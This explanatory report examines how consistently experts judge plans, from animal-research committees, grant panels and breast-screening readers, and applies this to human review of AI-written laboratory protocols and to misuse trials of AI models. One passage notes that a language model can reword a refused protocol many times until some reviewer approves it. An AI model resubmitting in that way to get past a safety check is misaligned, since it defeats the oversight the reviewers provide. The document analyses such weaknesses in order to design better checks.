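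Calculating how much of this uncertainty came from the graders requires their first scores. Scores given after discussion would understate the graders' share, because the experts had already influenced one another.

### When a low score is the dangerous mistake

In a misuse trial, unlike in laboratory approval, scoring a workable plan too low is more dangerous than scoring a defective plan too high. A score that is too low makes the model that helped write the plan look less capable than it is, and the company may then release the model with weaker safeguards.

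If a grader is equally harsh on both groups, the difference between their scores may not change. But harshness does affect conclusions about absolute scores, such as RAND's finding that no plan was satisfactory or OpenAI's count of answers that reached 8. It can also hide a difference between groups by pushing nearly everyone to the bottom of the scale, as may have happened in Reflection's trial. Scoring only the control group too low exaggerates the difference and makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which can delay a useful release.

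Experts' scores should be combined differently when deciding whether to run a plan than when testing whether a model is dangerous. Suppose three experts give a plan 4, 5 and 8. The average, 5.7, hides both the low score and the high one. Someone deciding whether to run the plan should want to know what the first expert found wrong, while someone testing whether the model is dangerous should be more interested in why the third expert thought the plan would work.

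RAND's discussion let both the lowest and the highest scorer explain their scores, which is better than averaging alone. But it began with the case against each plan, and the scores usually fell. The lower scores may have been more accurate. If they weren't, they made the AI model look safer than it is, which is the error that matters most in a misuse trial. Experts who normally review laboratory work may also be used to marking a plan down whenever they are in doubt, which protects people in a laboratory but can lead to the same error in a misuse trial.

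## How consistently experts judge plans written by people

Scientists have judged one another's plans for decades, in far larger numbers than AI-written plans, and have often agreed just as poorly. The way models write may therefore not be why experts disagree about AI-written plans. Experts agree better when they answer narrow questions about what a text contains than when they decide how good it is or whether the work should go ahead.

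### Fifty committees and 150 animal studies

The review of animal research in the United States is the closest precedent for approving an AI-written protocol before anyone runs it. At each research institution, a committee made up largely of the institution's own staff reviews animal experiments. *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research* (Plous and Herzog, 2001) tested whether another institution's committee would have made the same decision.

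The researchers recruited 50 randomly selected committees, paying each $400 in cash. Every committee supplied three plans for research on animal behaviour that it had recently reviewed. These plans, which committees call protocols, also have to justify the type and number of animals. The researchers removed everything that identified the university or the people involved, then sent each of the 150 plans to another participating committee for a fresh decision.

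In a public lecture, *The Animal Research Controversy*, Herzog (2013) said that the outside committee's decision differed from the home committee's 79% of the time. The two sets of decisions were statistically unrelated.

The 79% includes plans that both committees would have allowed in some form, because a committee can ask for changes before approving a plan. Outside committees approved as written only six of the plans that home committees had approved as written. Herzog seems to have put the number of plans home committees approved as written at 72, in which case the other 66 would make up more than half of the roughly 118 changed decisions. Requests for changes are normal. Varga (2013), in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, cites a study of Swedish committees that approved 18.1% of applications only after modifications.

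Refusals matter more for a safety check. The outside committees refused 17 plans, and the home committees had approved 16 of those. A number that high was almost inevitable, given how rarely the home committees withheld approval. *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (Hansen, Goodman and Chandna, 2012) reports that they approved 147 of the 150 plans, or 98%. Even if the other three plans had all been among the 17, the home committees would still have approved 14 of them.

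The published figures are enough to reconstruct a table:

| | Outside committee refuses | Outside committee does not refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home committee approves | 16 | 131 | 147 |
| Home committee does not approve | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 17 | 133 | 150 |

The committees agreed on 132 of the 150 plans, or 88%, if every decision by the outside committee except refusal counts as permission. On this count, AC1 is 0.86, kappa is 0.07, and specific agreement on withholding permission is 0.10. The same study can therefore show 79% disagreement or 88% agreement, depending on whether a request for changes counts as a different decision.

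The single plan that both committees stopped is not evidence of shared judgement, because home committees choosing their three plans at random would still have had about a 30% chance of including at least one of the 17. But three plans are also too few to show that the committees couldn't agree on refusals. The decisions as a whole are stronger evidence of inconsistency, because committees differed over which plans needed changes.

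Later writers have sometimes overstated the result. Rice (2011), in *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research*, wrote that other committees approved the plans "only a small percentage of the time". That can be true only of approval without changes, since outside committees refused 11% of the plans outright. Herzog was disappointed by the study's reception. He said animal-rights groups cited it often, while scientists mostly ignored it and nobody used it to make the committees work better.

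### What the home committee knew

A home committee may know the laboratory, its equipment and the applicant's earlier work, and it can ask the applicant what an unclear sentence means. The outside committees had only an anonymous text, and according to Rice, reviewers found about 35% of the plans mostly or entirely impossible to understand. A short conversation might have resolved some of their objections.

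Home committees may also have been too kind to their colleagues. Hansen and colleagues, two of whom worked for the animal-rights organisation PETA, favour this explanation. They found that animal researchers made up about two thirds of the average committee at 21 leading institutions and chaired nearly all of the committees. Members usually discuss plans in person and vote openly, and they will need the same colleagues to approve their own plans later. In Plous and Herzog's study, committees rated their own institution's plans more favourably than outsiders did.

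Approval rates can't distinguish local knowledge from local favouritism, because either would make the home committee more lenient. Sending each plan to two outside committees would help. If the outside committees agreed with each other much more than with the home committee, the cause would have to be something particular to the home committee. Giving one outside committee the home committee's background information could then show whether that information changed the decision.

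Committees follow different procedures, which could turn similar opinions into different decisions. As a partial test, Plous and Herzog also asked the outside committees' members to rate each plan independently. These members had the same text, had no local knowledge and were not judging a colleague's application. They still disagreed about the quality of the design, the clarity of the plan and its scientific value, with intraclass correlations in the range usually called poor.

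So favouritism towards colleagues can't explain all of the inconsistency. Missing local knowledge might explain more of it, because people may fill the gaps differently, as the physicians in the HealthBench study seem to have done.

### Why pain was easier to agree on

The members did agree about how much pain and distress a study would cause. Varga points out that this was the only aspect for which they had detailed classification criteria. American institutions have to sort the animals they use into categories, including no pain or distress, relieved pain or distress, and unrelieved pain or distress. No comparable scale exists for scientific value.

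Clear categories help but don't settle every case. Herzog described a colleague's plan, reviewed by his university's committee, to catch sparrows in nets, band them and draw blood with a needle. He asked three committee members which category the plan belonged in and got three different answers. They presumably agreed about what would happen to the birds but disagreed about whether being handled and pricked counts as distress.

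An earlier study found a similar division. According to Varga, Dresser (1989) gave 32 committees four invented plans involving common procedures. The committees generally agreed that the plans needed changes to reduce pain and other harm, but agreed less about how to judge whether the research justified using animals.

Practice may be part of the reason. *How animal ethics committees make decisions* (Milford, De Clercq and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies and found that committees generally discussed harms more often, and in more detail, than benefits. Pain therefore has the clearest criteria and gets the most discussion, and it may also depend most on facts. These studies don't show which of the three factors matters most. A laboratory can at least supply the criteria, for example by defining which omissions make a protocol defective.

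### Grants, conferences and journals

Grant reviewers also judge plans, although they decide which to fund rather than which are safe to run. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier et al., 2018), 43 reviewers assessed a common set of 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. The reliability of their scores was essentially zero. They also didn't agree on the applications' strengths and weaknesses, or on how many points to deduct for a given number of weaknesses.

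All 25 applications were eventually funded, some after revision. Reliability is lower when applications vary so little in quality, even if reviewers are careful, so the result is weak evidence about whether reviewers can tell a sound plan from a hopeless one. It is more informative about how consistently they judge plans near the top of the scale, which a funder with little money has to choose among.

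*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study and covers a wider range of applications. It analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders and found average intraclass correlations of 0.50 to 0.65. Each application had about five reviewers. If the correlations describe the reliability of their combined score, the reliability of a single reviewer would be only 0.17 to 0.27 by the Spearman-Brown formula. That would fit the earlier studies the paper cites, which found 0.17 to 0.37 for a single reviewer. At those values, a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach a combined reliability of 0.75.

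Stable differences in how strict reviewers were accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, compared with 24.1% for differences between applications. More than half was unexplained. The HealthBench study found much the same for physicians. Replacing an unusually harsh reviewer would therefore do little to improve overall agreement, though it could matter a great deal to the applicants that reviewer scores.

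Choosing more specialised reviewers may not raise agreement either. Hesselberg and colleagues expected hand-picked experts to agree more than general panel members, but the experts disagreed slightly more. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers with higher and lower expertise agreed about equally often on whether an application deserved funding. Pippin, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional animal care and use committees*, still recommend subject experts for animal research. They may be right, because an expert can notice a fatal flaw that a generalist would miss. If only one reviewer on a panel is an expert, noticing such a flaw will make the review more accurate but increase disagreement.

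Conference organisers can measure agreement more directly by having two committees judge the same papers. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS did this with 166 submissions in 2014, and the committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. When it repeated the experiment with 882 submissions in 2021, the committees disagreed on 23%. In both years, a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

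Overall agreement again makes the committees look more consistent than they were about acceptance, the rarer verdict. If each committee accepts about a quarter of papers, two committees choosing at random would disagree on about 37.5% of them. Relative to that baseline, kappa is about 0.3 for 2014 and a little under 0.4 for 2021, so the committees agreed well above chance but were far from interchangeable.

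In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence also tracked how often the 2014 papers were later cited. Reviewers' scores did not correlate with citations for accepted papers, but did for rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but they at least allow scores to be checked against something other than another reviewer's opinion.

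Agreement is no better among journal reviewers. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Average kappa was 0.17, and the average for intraclass and similar correlations was 0.34. Studies with more manuscripts tended to report lower agreement, so the small studies common in research on AI-written protocols may well overstate it.

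In the study of reviewer expertise, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones, even though their scores were further apart for the poorer applications. On the study's scale, 1 was excellent and the hypothetical threshold for funding was 2. Two reviewers who gave scores of 3 and 4 would therefore both reject an application, while two who gave 1.8 and 2.2 would disagree about funding it despite their closer scores.

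Agreement therefore depends more on where the threshold lies relative to most applications than on whether the applications are good or bad. In grant review, most applications fall on the refusal side, so reviewers can often agree to refuse without agreeing on much else. Most animal-research plans fall on the approval side, and the committees reviewing them rarely refused the same ones. A laboratory that approves most AI-written protocols resembles the animal-research committees more than the grant panels.

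### Describing a design and judging it

Two studies from 2026 help to separate questions of fact from questions of merit, though imperfectly. In *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (Rovera, Burlacu and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently read 24 published papers and answered questions about their methods. Some questions were about the type of design, such as whether the paper made a causal claim and which of six families of methods it used. Others were about how the researchers had applied the design, including the comparison group, data and robustness checks.

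Krippendorff's alpha was 0.93 for identifying the design and 0.75 for assessing its application. It was also higher for experiments (0.82) than for studies that try to make groups comparable by adjusting for their observed differences (0.65). That adjustment works only if it accounts for every important difference, which is harder to check than whether the researchers assigned people at random. But the figure for each method is based on two papers, so the order could easily change.

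An alpha of 0.75 is far higher than anything in grant or journal review. One likely reason is that the experts answered 9 to 16 multiple-choice questions about each design instead of giving an overall verdict. Many of the questions were close to factual, such as which estimator the researchers used. Two experts could give the same answers and still disagree about whether to trust the study. The experts were also judging finished papers, so they could look up what the researchers had done instead of guessing what they would do.

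In *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026), two university instructors independently graded 55 draft research proposals by computer science students. They used 36 criteria, most with only two or three possible scores. The average weighted percent agreement was 0.787, but alpha was 0.198.

| Part of the proposal | Weighted percent agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Form and structure | 0.97 | 0.33 |
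| Schedule | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| Language and quality | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Metadata | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Approach | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Motivation | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Methodology | 0.62 | 0.18 |

The two measures of agreement rank the criteria differently. By weighted agreement, the instructors agreed least on motivation, approach and methodology, which call for the most judgement. This seems to fit the same contrast between fact and merit. By alpha, they agreed least on metadata, which should be among the easiest things to check, and they agreed more on approach than on language. On some criteria, more than 90% of proposals received the same score, which raises percent agreement and lowers alpha. Zyska and colleagues therefore prefer weighted agreement, but the low alpha is still a reason for caution when graders need to notice the few proposals that fall short.

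Graders who notice the same flaw may still score it differently. In one proposal, the student never stated a clear research question. Both instructors noticed, but one gave 1 point out of 2 for that criterion and the other gave 0, because they disagreed about how much credit the proposal's general direction deserved. Similarly, two reviewers of a protocol might both notice that it doesn't state the glycerol concentration, and one might ask for a correction while the other rejects the plan.

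The instructors had guidelines, and either took part in regular calibration sessions or received a calibration video and a discussion with experienced colleagues. Grading and commenting on one proposal took an hour or two, so haste and lack of instruction are unlikely to be the main reasons for the low alpha. Splitting a plan into criteria seems to help most when graders can find the answer to each criterion in the text, and less when they must still judge quality, such as whether the methodology is good enough.

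### From human authors to language models

These studies make it unlikely that machine writing is the main cause of disagreement about AI-written plans. They don't show how closely experts would agree on a particular set of protocols, because the tasks differ in several ways.

Animal committees weigh animal welfare against the value of research, which a reviewer of a glycerol protocol doesn't have to do. Milford and colleagues also note that American committees rarely assess scientific validity and lack clear guidance on whether they should, so some of the inconsistency between committees may come from different ideas of their job. Reviewers might agree more about a routine protocol if they were told to judge only whether it is correct, complete and feasible. But the committee members in Plous and Herzog's study also disagreed about design and clarity, which would matter for any protocol.

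Human applicants are also a selected group. Most have scientific training and expect to carry out the plan themselves, so they have a reason to leave out impossible steps. Milford and colleagues found that committees often discussed applicants' credentials, and that earlier approval by a funder could influence how they judged scientific merit. A language model has no such laboratory record. Someone reviewing its protocol knows the local freezers and staff, as the home committee does, but like the outside committee has no author who remembers what an ambiguous step was supposed to mean.

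Without this selection, AI-written protocols might vary more in quality, which would raise the reliability of scores even if reviewers judged no better. Quality could also vary less, lowering reliability, if a laboratory uses one capable system whose protocols are all fairly good, as seems to have been the case with ProtoPilot. A reliability figure from grant applications therefore can't simply be applied to protocols.

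Fluency may also affect agreement. A muddled paragraph in a human plan can be a sign that the author hasn't thought a step through, and several reviewers may mark the plan down for it. Models tend to write just as fluently when they give a wrong temperature as when they give the right one, so reviewers would lose this shared clue and agreement could fall. But clearer writing would also remove some of the misunderstandings that troubled the outside committees, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

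In the best test, the same experts would grade human-written and AI-written protocols for the same tasks, without knowing which was which, and the study would report agreement separately for each. No published study seems to have done this. Si and colleagues' reviewers read both human and AI research proposals, but the published agreement figure combines the two. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, scientists agreed more about which criticisms were wrong when AI had written them than when people had, but they were judging criticisms of finished papers rather than plans.

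Such a test would need to be fairly large. Suppose two experts' scores correlate at 0.4 for human-written protocols and 0.2 for AI-written ones. Researchers would need about 325 protocols of each kind, each scored independently by two experts, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At 45 minutes per score, the scoring would take 975 hours of expert time.

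## What one reviewer's approval is worth, and what a second adds

If every plan is either defective or sound, two reviewers who disagree about a plan can't both be right. How often they disagree therefore sets a minimum on how often they are wrong, even if nobody runs the plans.

### The least error that disagreement implies

Reviewers A and B, who each refused 150 of 1,000 plans, gave opposite verdicts on 210 of them. Each of those 210 pairs contains exactly one wrong verdict, so at least 210 of their 2,000 verdicts are wrong:

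average error ≥ disagreement rate / 2 = 0.21 / 2 = 10.5%

A might be right every time and B wrong on 21% of the plans, but their average error can't be below 10.5%. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (Lampert, Stumpf and Gançarski, 2013) applies a general version of this bound to people who mark features in images. It works for any number of people and counts the minority's verdict on each item as the error. If three reviewers split two to one, at least one verdict in three is wrong. The bound comes from the engineer Padhraic Smyth, who suggested accepting a value of no more than 10% in experimental data, slightly below the 10.5% for A and B.

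A and B's average error is as low as 10.5% only if all 790 of their matching verdicts are right. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) derives a related limit by assuming that annotators tend to be right about the same items. Under that assumption, if A and B are equally accurate, their accuracy is at most √0.79, or 88.9%, slightly below the 89.5% that corresponds to a 10.5% error. A safety check needs a lower bound on accuracy, and both of these figures are upper bounds.

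The bound doesn't hold when a plan has no single right verdict. Suppose A and B disagreed about 60 of the 210 plans only because A had a new student in mind and B had an experienced colleague in mind. Then neither made an error on those 60, and their disagreements on the other 150 imply an average error rate of at least 7.5%.

The bound also doesn't distinguish missed defects from false alarms. If all 210 disputed plans are defective, A and B each wrongly approved 105 of them, and if all 210 are sound, each wrongly rejected 105.

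Whether a disagreement means that one reviewer missed a mistake or that the two differ in judgment probably depends on the task. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020), annotators searched 21 computer-written stories for mistakes and found 418. They disagreed most often because one annotator hadn't marked something that the others had, and on inspection it usually was a mistake. Reviewers looking for a wrong temperature may disagree for the same reason, but that probably doesn't explain disagreements about whether 80% glycerol is too strong.

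### Two explanations for the same verdicts

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 plans are defective. A and B could still be very different kinds of reviewer.

The two reviewers might err independently, each refusing 60% of defective plans and 10% of sound ones. Both would then refuse 36 of the 100 defective plans (0.6 × 0.6 × 100) and 9 of the 900 sound ones (0.1 × 0.1 × 900), which gives the 45 joint refusals in their table.

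The two reviewers might instead share a blind spot, like the two microbiologists whose teacher never mentioned the freezer. Both would catch the same 45 defective plans and miss the same 55, and they would disagree only about sound plans, but their table would still be the same in every cell.

| | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Defective plans that both refuse | 36 | 45 |
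| Defective plans that only one refuses | 48 | 0 |
| Defective plans that both approve | 16 | 55 |
| Sound plans that both refuse | 9 | 0 |
| Sound plans that only one refuses | 162 | 210 |
| Sound plans that both approve | 729 | 690 |
| Defective share of the 850 plans A approves | 4.7% | 6.5% |
| Defective share of the 745 plans both approve | 2.1% | 7.4% |
| Sound plans refused by A alone, without a second reviewer | 90 | 105 |
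| Sound plans refused if either reviewer can refuse | 171 | 210 |

If the reviewers' errors are independent, requiring B's approval as well as A's cuts the number of defective plans that go ahead from 40 to 16, but also blocks 81 more sound plans. If they share a blind spot, B catches no defective plans that A missed, and the defective share of approved plans rises from 6.5% to 7.4% because B removes 105 sound ones.

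Kappa, AC1 and agreement on refusals are the same in both cases because they are calculated from the same table, so agreement statistics alone can't show that a safety check works. If the reviewers with the blind spot learned to stop refusing sound plans, they would agree about all 1,000 plans, but the same 55 defective ones would still go ahead.

With more reviewers, a statistical model can estimate how reliable each one is, but only by assuming something about their errors. In *Inferring Ground Truth from Subjective Labelling of Venus Images*, Smyth, Fayyad and colleagues had four geologists mark possible volcanoes in radar images. The labels couldn't be checked against the planet's surface, so the researchers estimated each geologist's reliability from the pattern of labels. They guessed the true labels, calculated how reliable each geologist would be if those guesses were right, used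 the results to improve the guesses, and repeated the process. This method gave more weight to the two cautious geologists than to the two who marked volcanoes freely.

The same method could work for protocols with at least three reviewers. Two reviewers' verdicts provide only three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns (the share of defective plans, and a catch rate and false-refusal rate for each reviewer). Three reviewers provide seven numbers for seven unknowns. However, the method assumes that reviewers err independently of each other, both among sound plans and among defective ones. If all three approve the same 55 defective plans, the method will count those plans as sound, because the verdicts don't distinguish them from plans that are.

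To tell the two cases apart, a laboratory needs evidence beyond the reviewers' verdicts. It could pick 100 of the 745 jointly approved plans at random and run them, or have someone examine them far more thoroughly. It should find about two defective plans if the reviewers err independently and about seven if they share the blind spot. It could also give the reviewers protocols with known errors, such as the altered temperatures that Li and colleagues used to test LabCompiler, and count how many each reviewer catches. That measures the catch rate directly, though only for errors that somebody thought to plant. It also takes many planted errors, because a reviewer who catches 12 of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere between 36 and 81%.

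### Shared misses in breast screening

Breast screening, unlike protocol review, has independent evidence of whether reviewers were right, because many of the cancers that readers miss are found later. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, studied 401,682 women whose two readers did not see each other's decisions. They counted a woman as having cancer if doctors found it at that screen, at the next one or in between.

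Among the 315,395 women who had attended screening before, the readers agreed 97.2% of the time, so their average error had to be at least 1.4%. If every missed cancer and every recall without a cancer counts as an error, the actual average was 3.7%. (A reader who recalled nobody would have been wrong about only 1.8% of the women, which is a good reason not to judge a safety check by its overall error rate.)

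| Readers' decisions, previously screened women with cancer | Women |
|---|---|
| Both recalled | 2,564 |
| Only the first reader recalled | 211 |
| Only the second reader recalled | 338 |
| Neither recalled | 2,464 |

The first reader missed 2,802 of these women. The second reader recalled 52% of all the women with cancer, so if the two had erred independently, the second would have recalled about 1,460 of the 2,802. Instead, the second recalled 338, or 12%. Of the disagreements, 94% were about women without cancer. Readers with high recall rates also seemed to recall different extra women, most of whom didn't have cancer. These results look much more like the shared blind spot than like independent errors.

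However, not every shared miss was a mistake. Doctors found 2,117 of the 5,577 cancers only at the next screen, and many of those tumours must have been invisible or absent the first time, so no number of readers would have caught them. But if the readers' misses had been independent, only about 28 of the 2,464 cancers that neither reader caught would have been visible. The real number was probably higher, because faint tumours are hard for everyone to see. Similarly, protocol reviewers are likely to miss the same error when it looks like ordinary practice.

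Kappa for these women was 0.62 and AC1 was 0.97. The screening programme could not have learned from either statistic that both readers had cleared 2,464 women who had cancer, whether or not the cancer was visible.

### Asking until someone approves

A refusal stops a plan only if its author can't take it elsewhere. If reviewers err independently and catch 60% of defects, each new reviewer has a 40% chance of approving a defective plan. The chance that at least one of three will approve it is

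1 − 0.6³ = 78%

Suppose authors send every rejected plan to a second reviewer and, if necessary, a third, and one approval is enough to pass. Of the 1,000 plans, about 78 of the 100 defective ones and all but one of the 900 sound ones eventually pass. The defective share of approved plans is then 8.0%, compared with 4.7% after a single review and 10% with no review.

With the shared blind spot, resubmission changes nothing for defective plans, because 55 pass the first time and the other 45 never do. If the reviewers' errors are independent, a second reviewer is valuable when both must approve, because the second can catch defects the first missed. But when one approval is enough, independent errors make repeated submission dangerous, because a later reviewer may approve a defective plan that an earlier one rejected.

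Animal-research committees also seem to give applicants a chance to get a refused plan approved elsewhere. Of the 17 plans that Plous and Herzog's outside committees refused, other committees had already approved 16. A human applicant might hesitate to try several committees, but a language model can reword a refused protocol many times, taking only seconds for each version.

A laboratory can limit the problem by keeping a record of refusals and sending a revised plan back to the reviewer who refused the original. If that reviewer isn't available, a new one should see the earlier objection, preferably after recording their own verdict.

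### Rules for combining verdicts

When several people review a plan, the laboratory needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one decision. The table assumes 100 defective and 900 sound plans, independent errors, and reviewers like A and B, who each catch 60% of defects and wrongly reject 10% of sound plans.

| Rule | Defective plans approved | Sound plans refused | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
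| One reviewer decides | 40 | 90 | 1,000 |
| Two reviewers, either can veto | 16 | 171 | 1,850 |
| Two reviewers, average score, usual pass mark | 36 | 31 | 2,000 |
| Two reviewers, average score, stricter pass mark | 19 | 90 | 2,000 |
| Majority of three | 35 | 25 | 2,210 |
| Two reviewers, a stronger third settles disagreements | 26 | 17 | 2,210 |

The veto lets through the fewest defective plans. It needs 1,850 readings instead of 2,000 because the second reviewer can skip plans that the first refused. Compared with one reviewer, it stops 24 more defective plans, refuses 81 more sound ones and takes 850 more readings. At 45 minutes each, that is about 27 hours of expert time for every extra defective plan caught. Leaving aside reading time, the veto is worth having if running a defective plan does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as refusing a sound one, as is surely the case when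 the plan involves an organism that could hurt someone.

A majority vote among three reviewers cuts wrongful refusals from 90 to 25 but barely reduces the number of defective plans that pass, because two reviewers who miss a defect can outvote the one who sees it. The third reviewer only has to read the 210 plans on which the first two disagree, so a majority vote takes the same work and gives the same results as referring disagreements to an equally skilled colleague.

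An average of several scores is more reliable than a single score, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts, but a high score can cancel out a low one. With the usual pass mark, averaging lets through almost as many defective plans as one reviewer does. A stricter mark that keeps wrongful refusals at 90 lets through 19 defective plans, which looks better than the veto's trade-off. However, these figures assume that scores follow a bell curve, which may overstate the benefit of averaging. If a reviewer notices that tubes are going into a −20 °C freezer, that fact is enough to reject the plan, but it can be lost when the reviewer's 2 is averaged with a colleague's 9.

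Referring disagreements to a third person preserves the fact behind the disagreement, provided that person sees the reviewers' reasons as well as their verdicts. A discussion like the one RAND held can serve the same purpose. The last row of the table assumes a third reviewer who catches 80% of the disputed defects and wrongly rejects 5% of the disputed sound plans. With either method, the 16 defective plans that both reviewers approved get no further scrutiny.

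If every reviewer has the blind spot from the earlier example, all six rules let through the same 55 defective plans.

Screening programmes have tried two of these rules on a large scale. In a southern region of the Netherlands, either reader could have a woman recalled. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 examinations under this rule. The first reader's recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses and the second reader's additional recalls led to another 82, raising the detection rate from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 examinations. False recalls rose from 23.4 to 28.7 per 1,000. Each extra cancer came with about 6.5 extra false recalls, compared with fewer than 4 for each cancer that the first reader found. Coolen and colleagues considered this acceptable. The second reading was also cheap, since radiologists accounted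 for less than a tenth of the €66 cost of each examination.

English centres instead send disagreements to arbitration, in which a third reader or a group decides. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) examined a year of data on 805,206 women. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of them, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. After arbitration, the centres recalled 4.08%. They found 7,055 cancers, including 627 (8.9%) that only the second reader had flagged. Two readers with arbitration therefore found more cancers, with fewer recalls, than the first reader alone would have. In the table, referral likewise produces fewer errors of both kinds than one reviewer makes.

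The extra cancers were smaller and less aggressive on average, and some might never have caused harm. A second protocol reviewer may likewise catch mostly minor defects. If so, the number of defects caught will overstate the benefit.

Arbitration can also overrule a reader who was right. In the data that Quinn and colleagues analysed, at least one reader wanted to recall 3,113 of the previously screened women with cancer, but doctors found only 2,819 cancers at that screen, so at least 294 women had cancers that were found later. Some of these women may have had tests that found nothing, or cancers that developed after the screen, but in other cases arbitrators presumably overruled the reader.

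A smaller study casts some doubt on whether the second reader is worth paying for. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, double reading of mammograms from 28,636 women found 148 cancers and single reading found 137, a difference that was not statistically significant. Coolen and colleagues note that the researchers concluded double reading wasn't cost-effective. But the 8% gain is close to the nearly 10% that the second reader added in the large English study, and the smaller study may have had too few cancers to detect a gain of that size.

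Any of these rules works less well if the second reviewer knows what the first decided. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared English readers who could see the first reader's decision with readers who couldn't. When the first reader wanted a recall, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time without seeing that decision and 33.0% of the time after seeing it. When the first reader did not want a recall, seeing the decision made almost no difference. Screening centres largely set their own practice, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. The result is still consistent with the earlier concern about experts who confirm a score instead of giving their own. A second reader who goes along with the first also keeps the case out of arbitration.

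### The case for one reviewer

A second reviewer is sometimes a waste of time. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 plans are defective, because the laboratory does one kind of routine work and uses a model that is good at it. A reviewer like A misses four of them. A second reviewer with a veto would catch two or three of those four, refuse another 89 sound plans and spend about 670 hours reading. That is roughly 280 hours per defective plan caught, far more than the review saves if the worst outcome is a spoiled tube that takes ten minutes to replace.

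Other safeguards may work better than a second reviewer. In the original example, with 100 defective plans, suppose software catches half of the 40 that A approves and never stops a sound one. Twenty defective plans would go ahead, compared with 16 under a two-person veto, but wrongful refusals would stay at 90 instead of rising to 171. The software helps only if it detects errors that A misses. For example, it could compare every volume with the size of the tube, a check A may skip at the end of the week. Repeating checks that A already does well would add little.

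A checklist can help reviewers catch a problem they would all otherwise miss. If it includes storage temperature, even a reviewer who was never taught to consider it has to check. But whoever writes the checklist has to know about the problem, and a new kind of experiment can go wrong in ways that nobody has listed.

Screening again provides a test, though with old technology. *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?* describes a trial that compared two readers with one reader helped by software that marks suspicious areas. The single reader found nearly as many cancers as the pair (7.02 versus 7.06 per 1,000 women) but recalled more women (3.9% versus 3.4%). So one person with a good safeguard could match two at finding cancers, but with more false alarms.

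A sole reviewer may also be more careful. Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure their radiologists would have read the same way without a second reader behind them. If a second signature makes both people read less closely, the laboratory pays for two reviews but gets less than twice the checking a sole reviewer would do.

The case for relying on one reviewer's approval is strongest when the work is narrow, mistakes do little harm and failures show up quickly. It also helps if the laboratory limits the damage in advance, for example with a fixed list of materials, small volumes and a trial run before the full experiment. These limits reduce the harm from a defective plan that gets approved, whether or not any reviewer could have caught the defect. The case is weak for work with dangerous organisms or irreplaceable samples, and for unfamiliar methods, where it is hardest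 to know how often the reviewer catches defects.

### What automated laboratories check before a run

Laboratories that let models design experiments differ in what they check before running them. Qiu and colleagues' cell-culture laboratory requires a person to approve each protocol, while the chemists working with Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues approved limits for a whole series of runs.

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 to search for cheaper mixtures for making a protein without living cells. GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston ran them and returned the results. Over six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates and cut the cost of the protein by 40% compared with the best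 published result. People mostly prepared, loaded and unloaded materials.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* describes "strict programmatic validation before any experiment ran". Software checked each plate's layout, the controls, the number of repeats and the permitted volume of each ingredient. Other code then turned the design into instructions for the machines.

The project is close to an ideal case for light review. Each reaction used 20 microlitres, the list of ingredients was fixed at any given time, and a bad mixture used up a few wells and showed up as a poor yield. When GPT-5 suggested new ingredients, people decided which to obtain and add to the list. One expert spending 45 minutes on each plate would have needed 360 hours. Reviewing every mixture separately would have taken about 22,000 hours, mostly to predict results that the machines could measure.

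Software checks of a design can't show how the liquids will behave. In early rounds, wells that should have given identical results varied by more than 40% on some plates. Ginkgo's staff tested the stock solutions by hand, and the team changed several of them to stop ingredients settling out and make dispensing more accurate. Typical variation then fell to 17%. A human reviewer reading the designs might well have missed the problem too.

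Ginkgo Bioworks also sells access to its machines. It says customers can submit a protocol in ordinary language to an AI agent called EstiMate, which immediately assesses whether the equipment can run it and quotes a price. This assessment covers part of feasibility, but the equipment could run a protocol that has the wrong concentration, so a favourable result from EstiMate shouldn't count as a reviewer's approval.

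Michigan Public (2026) reports that Ginkgo's founders want to build laboratories where human scientists oversee robotic versions of themselves. Overseeing could mean approving each plan, watching a schedule on a screen or stepping in after something fails, and only approving the plan is a check before the run.

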